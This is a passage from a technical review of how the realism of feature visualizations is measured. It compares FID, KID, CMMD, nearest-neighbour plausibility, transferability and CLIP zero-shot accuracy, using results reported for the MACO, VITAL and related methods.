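Like FID, KID reduces several kinds of difference to one number, but it weights them differently. In the one-feature example above, with 2048 replaced by 1 in the kernel, the set with almost no variety gets a KID of 2.76 and the set with too much texture gets 11.63, although both have an FID of 0.64. This suggests that KID might penalize prototypes less for their lack of variety, but the balance in 2,048 dimensions depends on the actual embeddings. KID does not detect differences that appear only in the fourth moment or higher. Chong and Forsyth note that its estimates have relatively high variance, which they think is why few researchers adopted it. KID also depends, as FID does, on a network trained on ImageNet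 classes.

CMMD changes the network too. *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) describes it as MMD on CLIP embeddings, which come from a model trained on 400 million images with captions. Its kernel is Gaussian,

$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = 10.$$

A Gaussian kernel is characteristic, which means that the distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*). This is a theoretical advantage over FID and KID.

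The choice of $\sigma$ can make this advantage very small. If the software scales CLIP embeddings to length 1, as is common, no two embeddings can be more than 2 apart. The kernel then ranges only from 0.98 to 1 and is almost linear in the squared distance, so CMMD is close to $\|\mu_v - \mu_r\|^2/100$, a rescaled version of the mean term alone. *M3-Score* (2026), a set of scores for synthetic radiology images, also uses MMD on embeddings of length 1, but it sets the kernel width from the median distance between embeddings and averages over several widths, which avoids this problem.

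CMMD scores can also differ between implementations. For most of its experiments, *MSW* (2026) computes CMMD from 224-pixel images with an unbiased estimate, while CMMD's released code uses 336 pixels and a biased estimate. *MSW* also finds that resizing images for the FID and CMMD networks reduces a fine checkerboard pattern to 34–48% of its original amplitude. Checkerboards are a common fault of feature visualizations, so CMMD could underestimate how unnatural the visualizations look.

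Neither the MACO nor the VITAL benchmark reports KID or CMMD. For 500 visualizations, KID would be easier to add, since it uses the embeddings researchers already compute for FID. It also removes the bias FID has with small samples.

### The FID results for MACO

Fel and colleagues compare their visualizations with photographs from the ImageNet validation set. They say that they use the "last layer" of Inception-v3. Taken literally, this would be the layer of class outputs, but they probably mean the last pooling layer, as is usual for FID. Their scores are:

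| Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 230.68 | 241.68 | 312.66 |
| Fourier | 250.25 | 257.81 | 318.15 |
| CBR | 247.12 | 268.59 | 346.41 |

MACO has the best score on all three target networks, beating Fourier by 19.6 points on FlexiViT, 16.1 on ViT and 5.5 on ResNetV2. CBR, which optimizes pixels directly, scores 3.1 points better than Fourier on FlexiViT but 10.8 points worse on ViT and 28.3 points worse on ResNetV2. The target network matters more than the method here, since every method scores at least 60 points worse on ResNetV2 than on either transformer.

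All of these scores are very high by the standards of image generation. In *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching*, Saied and Fleuret (2026) improved the FID of an ImageNet generator from 28.0 to an estimated 12.2, using sets of 50,000 images. Some of the difference must come from the small sample in the MACO benchmark, but determining how much would require the score of 500 held-out photographs.

Fel and colleagues give no error bars. Repeating the optimization from new random starting points and with different classes would show how much the scores vary by chance. Other work allows a rough estimate. Chong and Forsyth found standard deviations of about 0.04 to 0.06 for sets of 50,000 generated images, and Bińkowski and colleagues found 0.2 to 0.5 in an artificial example with much higher FIDs. If the standard deviation scales as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of images, it would be ten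 times larger for 500 images, or between about 0.4 and 5 points. This rule may not hold with so few images, but the estimate suggests that chance could explain the 5.5-point lead on ResNetV2 and the 3.1 points between CBR and Fourier on FlexiViT. MACO's leads on the two transformers are probably too large to be due to chance.

However, error bars would not reveal the bias. In the artificial example of Bińkowski and colleagues, the estimates hardly varied, yet they gave the wrong ranking every time. The bias tends to be larger for sets with more spread, at least in simple Gaussian cases. MACO gives every image the same frequency magnitudes, which may reduce the spread of their embeddings and so make its bias smaller than that of Fourier or CBR. A smaller bias would help MACO on every target network, so MACO's consistent lead does not rule out this effect. KID would be a good test because it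 does not have this bias.

Undocumented differences in procedure may matter more than either chance or bias. In another table of the same paper, MACO's FID on FlexiViT is 211.0 and Fourier's is 259.0, a gap of 48 points instead of 19.6. MACO has the lower FID in both tables, which supports the claim that its images are closer to photographs than Fourier's on this network. But because the gap more than doubles from one table to the other, readers cannot tell how large the improvement is.

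### Realistic parts in the wrong arrangement

FID responds to many kinds of damage. Heusel and colleagues added noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls to photographs of faces, and FID rose steadily as the damage increased. It also rose steadily as they mixed in more unrelated ImageNet photographs. These changes affect texture and content throughout an image or a set. FID is much worse at detecting objects that look normal but are in the wrong place.

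Nachmias, Fried and Shamir (2022), in *Prediction of Scene Plausibility*, tested this with computer-generated images of rooms. They made over 36,000 images from 65 indoor scenes, and about a quarter of the images were plausible. In the others, they moved, rotated or resized between one and five objects, so that a desk floated, a chair stood upside down or a dinner plate lay on the floor. "Plausible" here refers to the arrangement of the room, not to the plausibility score in the MACO paper.

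They split the plausible and implausible images into two sets each, so that no scene appeared in more than one set, and computed FID between sets of 4,300 images. The results are averages over ten repetitions:

| Sets compared | FID |
|---|---|
| Plausible and plausible | 38.6 |
| Plausible and implausible | 39.25 and 38.76 |
| Implausible and implausible | 35.56 |

The Fréchet Inception Distance between two sets of plausible rooms was almost as large as the distance between a plausible set and an implausible one, with a difference of at most 0.65 points. The two implausible sets were about 3 points closer to each other than the two plausible sets were. People judging individual images could tell plausible from implausible rooms 92% of the time, although the researchers discarded about 70% of the answers because participants failed an attention check. Neural networks trained for the task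 reached 67% to 77% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

FID probably failed partly because Inception-v3's last pooling layer averages each feature over all positions in the image, so a floating desk contributes much the same features as a desk on the floor. The sets also showed different rooms, and the differences between rooms may have hidden the smaller effect of moving a few objects. The experiment therefore does not prove that FID ignores arrangement completely. Comparing the same rooms before and after the changes would be a more sensitive test.

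Without the baseline of 38.6 between plausible rooms, an FID of 39 would have looked like clear evidence that the implausible rooms are unrealistic.

Feature visualizations often show convincing parts of an object but get their number or arrangement wrong. An image for a dog class may contain convincing fur, eyes and paws, but have too many eyes or paws that are not attached to legs. If a new method corrected the textures but left the parts scattered, its FID could improve a great deal even though the images still showed no complete dog.

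## Nearest-neighbour distance as a plausibility score

The plausibility score of Fel and colleagues starts from a separate distance for each visualization, so it can show which images in a set look unnatural, unlike FID, which gives one number for the whole set. They adapted the score from a method for detecting inputs unlike a classifier's training images.

### Deep-KNN

An ImageNet classifier assigns one of its 1,000 classes to any image, even a photograph of something that belongs to none of them. Out-of-distribution detection tries to flag such inputs. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, proposed a simple detector, now known as Deep-KNN:

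1. Feed every training image to the network and record its embedding $\phi(x)$ at the penultimate layer, just before the class outputs.
2. Divide each embedding by its length, $z = \phi(x)/\|\phi(x)\|$, so that only its direction matters.
3. Do the same for the new image to get $z^*$, and compute its Euclidean distance to every training embedding.
4. Sort these distances and take the $k$-th smallest, $r_k(z^*)$.
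5. Flag the image if $r_k(z^*)$ is above a threshold.

The threshold is usually the 95th percentile of distances for images from the training distribution, so setting it requires no examples of unusual images.

The distance is a stand-in for density. With $n$ training images and embeddings of $m$ dimensions, Sun and colleagues estimate the density of training images at $z^*$ as

$$\hat p(z^*) = \frac{k}{c\,n\,r_k(z^*)^{m-1}},$$

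where $c$ is a constant. The exponent is $m-1$ because embeddings of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere. A short distance means that training images are dense around $z^*$.

They tested the detector on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using photographs from four datasets whose categories do not overlap with ImageNet's. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet images, the detector wrongly accepted 54.68% of the outside photographs on average. The rate was 10.90% for close-up photographs of textures and 78.15% for photographs of places. Many feature visualizations look more like textures than scenes, so this kind of distance could be good at detecting them. It is much worse at detecting ordinary photographs with the wrong content, at least when the search covers all classes.

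### How the MACO benchmark adapts it

Fel and colleagues use $k = 1$ and search only among ImageNet photographs of the visualized class, which should reduce the problem with wrong content. They also take embeddings from "intermediate layers" instead of the penultimate layer and report the distance itself rather than comparing it with a threshold. The published figure for each method is presumably the average over its visualizations.

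Dropping the threshold removes a baseline, because in Deep-KNN the threshold also indicates how far a natural image typically lies from its neighbours.

The paper leaves out much of what a reader would need to recompute the score:

- which layers it uses, and how it combines them
- whether it averages each feature over the image or keeps a separate value for every position
- whether it scales the embeddings to length 1
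- how many photographs of each class it searches, and whether they come from the training or validation set

The software documentation does not fill these gaps. *Explanations toolbox for Tensorflow 2*, the package page for Xplique, an open-source library that includes MACO, lists metrics only for attribution methods, which show where in an image a network finds its evidence. Another Xplique page, *Modern Feature Visualization (MaCo)*, explains how to generate the images but not how to score them. The library's default settings also differ from those in the paper. Its crops shrink from 50% to 5% of the image during optimization, whereas the paper draws crop sizes around a fixed average of 25%, so someone using the defaults would be scoring somewhat different images.

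### One image against a set

Because nearest-neighbour distance compares a single image with a set, rather than one set with another, researchers can rank individual visualizations, find the classes for which a method fails, and compute error bars from the spread of the distances. It also avoids the small-sample bias of FID because it doesn't require estimating a covariance matrix. With a fixed reference set, the average over 500 visualizations is an unbiased estimate of the average over many more.

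Unlike FID, the plausibility score also does not penalize prototypes for lacking variety. This becomes a weakness when a method produces several visualizations of each class, because ten copies of one good image score as well as ten different good images.

### Effects of the settings

**The number of neighbours.** With $k = 1$, the score depends on a single reference image. If the "tiger" folder contains one drawing of a tiger, a visualization that resembles the drawing gets a plausible score even if it is far from all the other images. The detector in pytorch-ood also uses the distance to the nearest neighbour (*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.knn*). But Sun and colleagues tried values of $k$ from 1 to 5,000 and got the best detection on ImageNet with $k = 1{,}000$. When they kept only 1% of the training images, the best value was 10. A small $k$ also makes the distance a poor estimate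 of density. The error bound they cite contains the term $\sqrt{1/k}$, which does not shrink for $k = 1$ however many reference images there are.

The choice of layer partly determines which kind of realism the score measures, because early layers respond mostly to edges and textures, while late layers respond more to whole objects. Intermediate layers also preserve information about position. If the researchers compared activations position by position, a tiger on the left of one image would be far from the same tiger on the right of another. If they averaged over positions first, the score would be largely insensitive to how the parts are arranged, as FID seems to be. When a score adds up distances from several layers without rescaling them, the layer with the largest distances contributes the most to the score.

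Normalizing the embeddings to length 1 reduced Deep-KNN's false acceptance rate for outside images by 61.05 percentage points. Sun and colleagues explain that familiar images tend to have longer embeddings than unfamiliar ones, and long embeddings can be far apart even when the images are similar.

Without normalization, a bland image can therefore seem more plausible than a photograph. Suppose two photographs have embeddings of length 10 at right angles to each other. They are about 14.1 apart, but an image that activates no features has an embedding of zero, which is only 10 from each. Conversely, a visualization with very strong activations might seem implausible because its embedding is much longer than those of photographs, even if it points in the same direction.

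Fel and colleagues probably did not normalize the embeddings. Two embeddings of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, and the scores they report are above 1,000. Normalized embeddings could give such scores only if the researchers summed distances over many images and several layers.

**The size of the reference set.** A larger reference set is more likely to contain a photograph close to a given visualization. For most classes, ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs but only 50 validation photographs. If the photographs of a class varied in 10 independent directions, the density formula gives a reduction of about 28% in the nearest-neighbour distance when the reference set grows from 50 to 1,300 photographs. With 20 directions, the reduction would be about 15%.

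Deep-KNN's error barely depends on the number of training images. On the ResNet-50, it averaged 54.32% with 1% of the images and 54.68% with all of them. The detector scales $k$ with the size of the training sample and sets its threshold on natural images, so a general shift in the distances makes little difference. But a raw distance with $k$ fixed at 1 has neither adjustment, so such a shift changes the score directly.

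### The plausibility results for MACO

The main benchmark of Fel and colleagues gives these scores, where lower is better:

| Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1473 | 1097 | 1248 |
| Fourier | 1815 | 1817 | 1837 |
| CBR | 1866 | 1920 | 1933 |

MACO's images are closest to photographs on all three target networks. Its distances are 19% shorter than Fourier's on FlexiViT, 40% shorter on ViT and 32% shorter on ResNetV2. The ResNetV2 result is surprising because MACO's FID was only 5.5 points better than Fourier's there. The two scores may differ because the plausibility score compares each visualization with its own class, and a pooled FID does not.

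On FlexiViT, Fourier has a better plausibility score than CBR (1815 against 1866), but CBR has a slightly better FID. On the other two networks, Fourier is better than CBR on both scores. Neither gap on FlexiViT is large, and the paper gives no error bars. If plausibility distances varied by 20% from class to class, a difference of 51 points between two independent averages of 500 images would be only a little over two standard errors. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the scores measure different things, although they do by construction.

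Raw plausibility scores are not comparable even between tables in the same paper. In a test of MACO's components on FlexiViT, the full method scores 571.68 and Fourier scores 673.3, compared with 1473 and 1815 in the other table. Each method's FID differs by less than 10% between the tables. A large change in the images would probably have changed the FIDs more, so the researchers more likely computed the plausibility score differently, for example from other layers. MACO's score is 15% lower than Fourier's in the component test and 19% lower in the other table. Ratios between methods thus seem more stable than the distances, although two methods on one network are not much evidence.

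The paper also does not make clear which network supplied the embeddings. Its phrase "the network's intermediate layers" suggests the target network. But Fourier's scores on the three target networks differ by little more than 1%, and layers from such different architectures would normally produce distances on different scales. A single reference network for all three columns would explain the similar scores more easily. If each column does use its own target network, comparing scores across columns is meaningless.

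### Why an average image can beat a photograph

A short distance to the nearest photograph does not mean that an image is a typical photograph. Suppose the embeddings of a class follow a standard Gaussian distribution in 2,048 dimensions, so that every feature is independent and has mean 0 and variance 1. As with an FID computed class by class, a random photograph $x$ then has twice the expected squared distance from another photograph $y$ that the class mean has:

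$$\mathbb{E}\|x-y\|^2 = 2 \times 2048 = 64^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\|y-0\|^2 = 2048 \approx 45^2.$$

Two photographs are therefore about 64 apart, while an image whose embedding lies exactly at the mean is only about 45 from each of them. The plausibility score uses the nearest photograph instead of a random one, but this makes little difference in so many dimensions, because almost all the distances are nearly the same:

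| Image to be scored | Distance to a random photograph | Nearest of 50 | Nearest of 1,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new photograph of the class | 64 | 62 | 61 |
| An image at the class mean | 45 | 44 | 43 |

The image at the mean scores much better than a real photograph, even though no photograph lies near the mean. The photographs form a thin shell around it, at a distance of about 45.

The example depends on several assumptions. Real features are correlated, so embeddings vary in far fewer than 2,048 independent directions, and with few directions the nearest photograph can be very close. In two dimensions, 1,300 samples would be so dense that the mean and a typical photograph would both usually have a neighbour within about 0.1. Real classes also may not form a single round cloud. Sun and colleagues tested each class's embeddings and found that they were not normally distributed. If a class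 consists of two separate groups, such as close-ups and distant views, the mean may lie between them, far from any photograph.

Normalization does not remove the effect. Suppose all embeddings have length 1 and any two photographs of a class have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so they are 1 apart. If there are many photographs, their average, rescaled to length 1, has a cosine similarity of about $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$ with each of them and is therefore only 0.77 away.

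The example also assumes that an image with an average embedding exists and that a visualization method can find it. VITAL does something similar by matching a synthetic image to activation values averaged over 50 photographs. Görgün and colleagues compared the resulting images with photographs of five dog breeds by mapping their penultimate-layer embeddings to two dimensions with t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbouring points close together.

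The photographs formed a separate cluster for each of the five breeds. VITAL's images consistently fell at the centres of the right clusters, and the supplement reports a similar pattern for other architectures. Fourier-based visualizations all fell at a single point away from the photographs. DeepInversion's images fell in the right clusters, although the researchers found it hard to recognize a dog in them.

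Görgün and colleagues use the plot to judge how realistic and distinct the visualizations are. It supports the claim that VITAL's images are distinct, because each lies in the cluster of its own breed. But we would also expect an averaged image to lie at the centre of its cluster, and the example above shows that such a position can be untypical of photographs. We can't tell from the plot how far this applies to VITAL, because t-SNE does not preserve distances reliably and the centre of a cluster on the map may not be its mean in the original space. We could find out by measuring distances in the original space. If VITAL's images were closer to their nearest photographs than held-out photographs are, they would be more average than real images, not more realistic.

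Another weakness is that DeepInversion's images would probably get good nearest-neighbour scores in this layer, since they lie among the right photographs, even though people struggle to see the dog in them.

### Mahalanobis distance, precision and density

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding $z$ lies from the class mean $\mu_c$, relative to how much photographs vary in each direction:

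$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)}.$$

A deviation counts for more in directions where photographs hardly vary. This solves the problem of scale but requires inverting the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. With 1,300 photographs and 2,048 features, the covariance matrix of a single class has no inverse, so researchers have to pool several classes or modify the matrix.

Sun and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance was usually worse than Deep-KNN at detecting outside images. With the ResNet-50, it wrongly accepted 87.43% of them, compared with 54.68% for Deep-KNN. Deep-KNN was also better on all four datasets with a ViT. In the CIFAR-10 tests, however, Mahalanobis distance was better on three of five datasets, and its average was worse only because it did very badly on the other two.

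For feature visualizations, Mahalanobis distance worsens the problem with average images. An image at the class mean has a distance of zero, the best possible score, while photographs in the Gaussian example have a distance of about 45.

Precision and density come from research on image generators. Both use a ball around each reference photograph, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other photographs. Precision is the share of synthetic images that fall inside at least one ball. Density is the number of balls each synthetic image falls into, divided by $k$ and averaged over the synthetic images. Photographs from the same distribution as the reference photographs have an expected density of about 1.

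Because the size of the balls depends on the spacing of the photographs, multiplying all the embeddings by a constant changes neither score. Using these scores would therefore avoid the kind of scale mismatch seen between MACO's two tables. Precision is sensitive to outliers because an unusual photograph has a very large ball, which can make many bad visualizations count as realistic. Density reduces this problem because being inside one ball adds only $1/k$ to an image's score.

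Neither precision nor density penalizes an average image. In the Gaussian example with 1,300 photographs and $k = 5$, the balls have a radius of about 62 and the mean is about 45 from each photograph, so it lies inside every ball. Its precision is 1, and its density is $1300/5 = 260$.

It would be better to compare each visualization's nearest-neighbour distance with the distances of held-out photographs of the same class. Researchers could report the share of those photographs that are closer to their nearest neighbour than the visualization is to its own. A share near 100% would mean that the visualization is unusually far from photographs, and a share near 0% would mean that it is suspiciously close, either because it copies a photograph or because it is too average. Typical photographs would lie in between.

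## Recognition by other classifiers and by CLIP

A visualization of the "tiger" output can lie close to tiger photographs in feature space even if nobody can tell what it shows. Recognition scores test for this by counting how often a classifier assigns visualizations to the intended class:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_c g_c(x_i) = y_i\right].$$

Here $x_i$ is a visualization of class $y_i$, $g_c$ is the classifier's score for class $c$, and each correct classification adds 1 to the sum. Published versions use the target network itself, another ImageNet network or CLIP as the classifier.

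### The target network's accuracy on its own visualizations

A network does not always recognize its own visualizations, even though the optimization raises the class score in that network. With a ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues measured recognition rates of 100% for DeepInversion, 99.90% for VITAL, 29.43% for MACO and 21.30% for Fourier.

A network's accuracy on its own visualizations depends partly on the optimization objective, regardless of how the images look. With MACO and Fourier, accuracy can be low even when the optimization succeeds, because they maximize the class logit, which can rise a lot without becoming the highest one. If tiger stripes raise the "tiger" logit to 20 and the "tiger cat" logit to 21, the network classifies the image as "tiger cat". Plug-In Inversion instead minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which also pushes the other classes down. Its images reached 100% accuracy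 on ConvNeXt-base, DenseNet121 and ViT-L-32.

High accuracy is weak evidence of a good image. Yin and colleagues compared DeepInversion with DeepDream, which uses the same pixel penalties but does not match the channel statistics. ResNet-50 recognized 100% of the images from both methods, but four other ImageNet classifiers recognized only 6.7% to 28.0% of the DeepDream images.

In another experiment, on CIFAR-10, images optimized without any penalty looked like noise, although the ResNet-34 used to generate them classified them correctly. A ResNet-18 trained only on these images reached 13.61% accuracy on real photographs, where guessing would give 10%. A ResNet-18 trained on DeepInversion images reached 91.43%.

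### Transferability to other classifiers

An image that exploits a quirk of one network is less likely to fool a different one. Fel and colleagues therefore gave their visualizations to six other classifiers and called the resulting accuracy the transferability score. Each cell shows MACO's percentage, then Fourier's:

| Classifier | FlexiViT images | ViT images | ResNetV2 images |
|---|---|---|---|
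| MobileNet | 68 / 38 | 48 / 37 | 93 / 36 |
| VGG16 | 64 / 30 | 50 / 30 | 90 / 20 |
| Xception | 85 / 61 | 73 / 62 | 97 / 64 |
| EfficientNet | 88 / 25 | 63 / 25 | 82 / 21 |
| ConvNeXt | 96 / 52 | 84 / 55 | 93 / 60 |
| DenseNet | 84 / 32 | 66 / 31 | 93 / 25 |
| Mean of the six | 81 / 40 | 64 / 40 | 91 / 38 |

MACO is ahead in all 18 comparisons. Its smallest lead is 11 percentage points. That is about 3.5 standard errors if each percentage comes from 500 independent images, or about 2 if the 500 images are split across the three target networks. In either case, chance is unlikely to explain a lead this consistent across classifiers.

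The transferability results do not match the FID results. MACO had its worst FID on ResNetV2, where it beat Fourier by only 5.5 points. Yet its ResNetV2 images are the easiest to recognize on average, and they lead Fourier's by more than 50 percentage points. This may be because all six classifiers are convolutional networks, like ResNetV2, while FlexiViT and ViT are transformers. However, Fourier's images transfer about equally well from all three targets, so a shared architecture can't be the whole explanation. Adding a few transformers to the six classifiers would help settle this.

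The choice of classifiers can also decide which method scores higher. Ghiasi and colleagues tested images from a ResMLP on a large collection of networks. Most of the networks recognized the Plug-In Inversion images more often, but a few did so much better on the DeepDream images that DeepDream had the higher mean accuracy, 51.3% against 49.2%. Papers should report the results for each classifier, as Fel and colleagues do.

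The 93% in the MACO paper may well be higher than the accuracy for photographs, which the paper doesn't report. In the test by Yin and colleagues, ResNet-18 recognized 94.4% of DeepInversion's images, although its accuracy on ImageNet photographs is only 69.8%. High transferability therefore means that an image is easy to classify, not that it is realistic.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree about MACO

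Other networks recognized 82% to 97% of MACO's ResNetV2 images, but when Görgün and colleagues reran MACO, ResNet50 recognized only 29.43% of the images optimized for it. These results are hard to reconcile, even though the measurements differ. A target network normally recognizes its own visualizations at least as often as other networks do, so ResNetV2 probably recognized nearly all of its images in the MACO paper.

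Görgün and colleagues kept MACO's original noise and crop settings. The main differences are these:

| | Fel and colleagues | Görgün and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target network | ResNetV2 | ResNet50 |
| Network that classifies the images | Six others | ResNet50 itself |
| Optimizer | NAdam, learning rate 1.0 | Adam, learning rate 1.0 |
| Image size | 512 pixels | 224 pixels (29.43%) and 1,024 pixels (2.10%) |

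The choice of target network could explain much of the gap. In the rerun, MACO's own-network accuracy ranged from 9.20% on DenseNet121 to 66.07% on ConvNeXt-base at the same image size. Nobody has published MACO's own-network accuracy for ResNetV2, a revised version of the ResNet design.

One paper uses Adam and the other NAdam, which is Adam with a different form of momentum. Both use the same learning rate, so this difference seems too small to matter much. The number of steps could matter more. Fel and colleagues ran 256 steps, while Görgün and colleagues list neither the number of steps nor the number of crops per step among their MACO settings.

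The MACO team's own libraries have different defaults for these numbers, so they don't establish which values are right. Xplique defaults to 256 steps with 32 crops per step. Serre Lab's *Horama*, a PyTorch library that also implements MACO, defaults to 1,000 steps with 6 crops per step. Horama's documentation warns users to match the range of pixel values to the model's preprocessing. A mismatch would give the network images with the wrong brightness and contrast, though there is no evidence of this mistake in either paper.

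Image size alone probably does not explain the gap. Accuracy in the rerun fell at the higher resolution, so using the MACO paper's 512 pixels would have widened the gap, unless accuracy peaks near that size.

How the researchers cropped the images before classifying them may matter more. Fel and colleagues do not say whether they used their central FID crop when testing transferability too. If they did, each classifier received patterns close to the scale at which MACO optimized them. Görgün and colleagues presumably classified whole images, in which every pattern appears at about half that scale. A network might recognize a shark's head that fills its input but fail to recognize many small ones.

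Classifying the same image files both ways would test this explanation. Until someone does, the 93% on MobileNet is a result for one target network and one undocumented procedure, and we shouldn't expect MACO to reach it in general. The rerun also makes MACO's advantage over Fourier seem less certain. MACO leads by only 8 points on ResNet50, and Fourier's own-network accuracy is higher on DenseNet121.

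### CLIP zero-shot accuracy

The ImageNet classifiers in these tests learned from the same photographs and labels. CLIP learned from images with captions, so it is a more independent judge. It also has no fixed list of classes, which means that researchers have to describe the classes in words. Görgün and colleagues used the version called ViT-B/32 as follows:

1. Put each ImageNet class name into 80 templates, such as "a photo of a tiger" and "a picture of a tiger".
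2. Compute a text embedding for each of the 80 phrases and average them, so that the result depends less on any one wording.
3. Compute the image embedding of the visualization.
4. Choose the class whose averaged text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding.

If $v(x)$ is the image embedding and $t_{c,j}$ the text embedding of class $c$ in template $j$, CLIP's answer is

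$$\hat{c}(x) = \arg\max_c \cos\left(v(x),\; \frac{1}{80}\sum_{j=1}^{80} t_{c,j}\right).$$

The method is called zero-shot because CLIP needs no additional training for the task (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026). Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give 0.1% accuracy.

CLIP zero-shot accuracy differs from the CLIP score common in research on image generators. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) defines the CLIP score as the similarity between an image and its text prompt. Zero-shot accuracy depends only on which class name is most similar to the image, so an image can match "tiger" poorly and still count as correct if it matches the other 999 names even worse.

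This also makes zero-shot accuracy insensitive to style. Many of the templates mention photographs, but they do so for every class. An image that does not look like a photograph therefore loses similarity with all classes, which should leave their ranking mostly unchanged.

The results for ResNet50 are below. FID uses features from ResNet50, and the photographs are ones that ResNet50 classifies correctly.

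| Images | Own-network accuracy | FID | CLIP accuracy | Correct class in CLIP's top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | – | – | 69.11% | 92.23% |
| VITAL | 99.90% | 58.79 | 66.62% | 92.56% |
| DeepInversion, batches of 64 | 100% | 35.76 | 29.90% | 55.20% |
| DeepInversion, one image at a time | 100% | 123.77 | 4.73% | 12.63% |
| MACO | 29.43% | 360.74 | 12.87% | 29.73% |
| Fourier | 21.30% | 422.44 | 6.73% | 18.27% |

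CLIP recognizes VITAL's images almost as often as it recognizes photographs, and more than twice as often as DeepInversion's. Own-network accuracy is close to 100% for both methods, so it doesn't show this difference. The two accuracies can even give opposite rankings. MACO's images for ConvNeXt-base have a higher own-network accuracy than its images for ViT-L-32 (66.07% versus 24.87%) but a lower CLIP accuracy (7.20% versus 17.53%).

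DeepInversion's 29.90% with CLIP is surprisingly low, because four ImageNet classifiers recognized 80.1% to 94.4% of its ResNet-50 images in the test by Yin and colleagues. ImageNet networks may share shortcuts, such as responding to the same textures, which DeepInversion reproduces and CLIP relies on less.

But the images also came from different runs. Yin and colleagues optimized 1,216 images at a time, while Görgün and colleagues optimized only 64. Batch size matters, because CLIP's accuracy fell to 4.73% when DeepInversion optimized single images. Giving CLIP and the ImageNet classifiers the same images would help separate these explanations.

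### Why FID and CLIP choose different winners on ResNet50

DeepInversion has the better FID on ResNet50 (35.76 against 58.79), but VITAL's CLIP accuracy is almost 37 points higher. With 3,000 visualizations per method, that gap is much too large to be due to chance.

The methods optimize different things, and DeepInversion comes close to optimizing FID directly because both compare statistics of ResNet50's features over many images at once. These statistics can match those of real images even if many of the generated images show no clear object.

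VITAL matches each image to an average over photographs of its class, which makes the images easy to recognize but probably less varied than photographs. The same trade-off appeared when averaging over fewer photographs improved VITAL's FID but lowered its CLIP accuracy.

For class visualizations, CLIP's ranking seems more useful in this case. Someone who wants to know what the "tiger" output represents gains little from images with natural statistics if most of them don't show a recognizable tiger. People in the user study by Görgün and colleagues also preferred VITAL. However, CLIP's result doesn't show that VITAL's images are more natural. FID can also change depending on the network used to compute it.

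### Recognizable images that do not look natural

Plug-In Inversion gives the clearest example of images that classifiers recognize even though they look unrealistic. Its random colour shifts made the images easier to recognize, even though they produce unnatural colours and, as Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge, seem counterproductive. Other classifiers recognized 77.0% of the images optimized for a ViT, compared with 35.2% for DeepDream.

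A very simple network can detect that feature visualizations are unnatural. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) describes a six-layer network trained to separate ImageNet photographs from visualizations made with the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues. The visualizations came from the 1,000 class outputs of an InceptionV1 network and included intermediate steps of the optimization. When tested on photographs mixed with visualizations of classes absent from its training data, the detector was right 99.49% of the time.

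This result covers one older method, and the early steps of an optimization may be especially easy to detect. Running the same test on newer methods would usefully supplement recognition scores. If CLIP recognized a method's images and the detector did not flag them, that would be much stronger evidence of realism than high CLIP accuracy alone.

### Shared shortcuts and spurious cues

Classifiers can agree on an image's label and still be wrong. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune reported in 2015 that image classifiers could confidently label images that people cannot recognize. Testing an image on several networks helps catch such errors, but less so if the networks have learned the same shortcuts from the same data.

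CLIP also relies on shortcuts such as colour. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) tested it on photographs of 37 kinds of fruit and vegetables. Accuracy fell from 81.02% on the standard photographs to 51.25% on examples with unusual colours, and CLIP's predictions for a yellow eggplant included lemon.

This might put Plug-In Inversion at a disadvantage. CLIP recognized 17.53% of its ResNet50 images, compared with 29.90% of DeepInversion's, even though Ghiasi and colleagues found that Plug-In Inversion showed objects more clearly. The fruit experiment used a different version of CLIP, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to colour. Scoring greyscale versions of both sets of images would give some indication.

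Recognition scores can also penalize a visualization for accurately showing what a network relies on. If a network identifies cows mainly by the grass around them, a faithful visualization of its "cow" output would be mostly grass, and a classifier that has learned what cows look like should reject it. A method that added a convincing cow would score better but hide the network's reliance on grass. Fel and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, writing that showing spurious features may require images that depart from natural frequency spectra, and that such images might get lower scores.

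If the other classifiers had also learned to rely on grass, they would recognize the same visualization. High transferability would then show that the shortcut is common among networks trained on ImageNet. CLIP might recognize it too, since captions that mention cows often accompany pictures of fields.

A visualization that only the target network recognizes could be either an adversarial pattern or an accurate picture of a spurious cue. Testing the suspected cue in ordinary photographs can help researchers tell which it is. For example, if a "cow" visualization shows grass, and adding grass to photographs raises the target network's "cow" score, then the visualization has revealed a cue the network uses, even though every other classifier rejected it.

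## How the scores change with the reference network

In their supplement, Görgün and colleagues computed FID for the same visualizations using ResNet50 features and the target network's own features. Comparing the two sets of scores shows how much FID depends on the reference network.

### The same images in two networks

Each cell below gives the FID in ResNet50 features, then the FID in the target network's own features. All images are 224 pixels wide, and DeepInversion used batches of 64. The table leaves out ResNet50 as a target because its two scores are identical.

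| Method | ConvNeXt-base | DenseNet121 | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 88.63 / 3.92 | 79.40 / 0.27 | 128.02 / 126.29 | 174.31 / 147.33 |
| DeepInversion | – | 93.26 / 0.20 | – | – |
| Plug-In Inversion | 405.50 / 92.37 | 377.92 / 1.23 | 274.28 / 537.32 | 270.20 / 293.02 |
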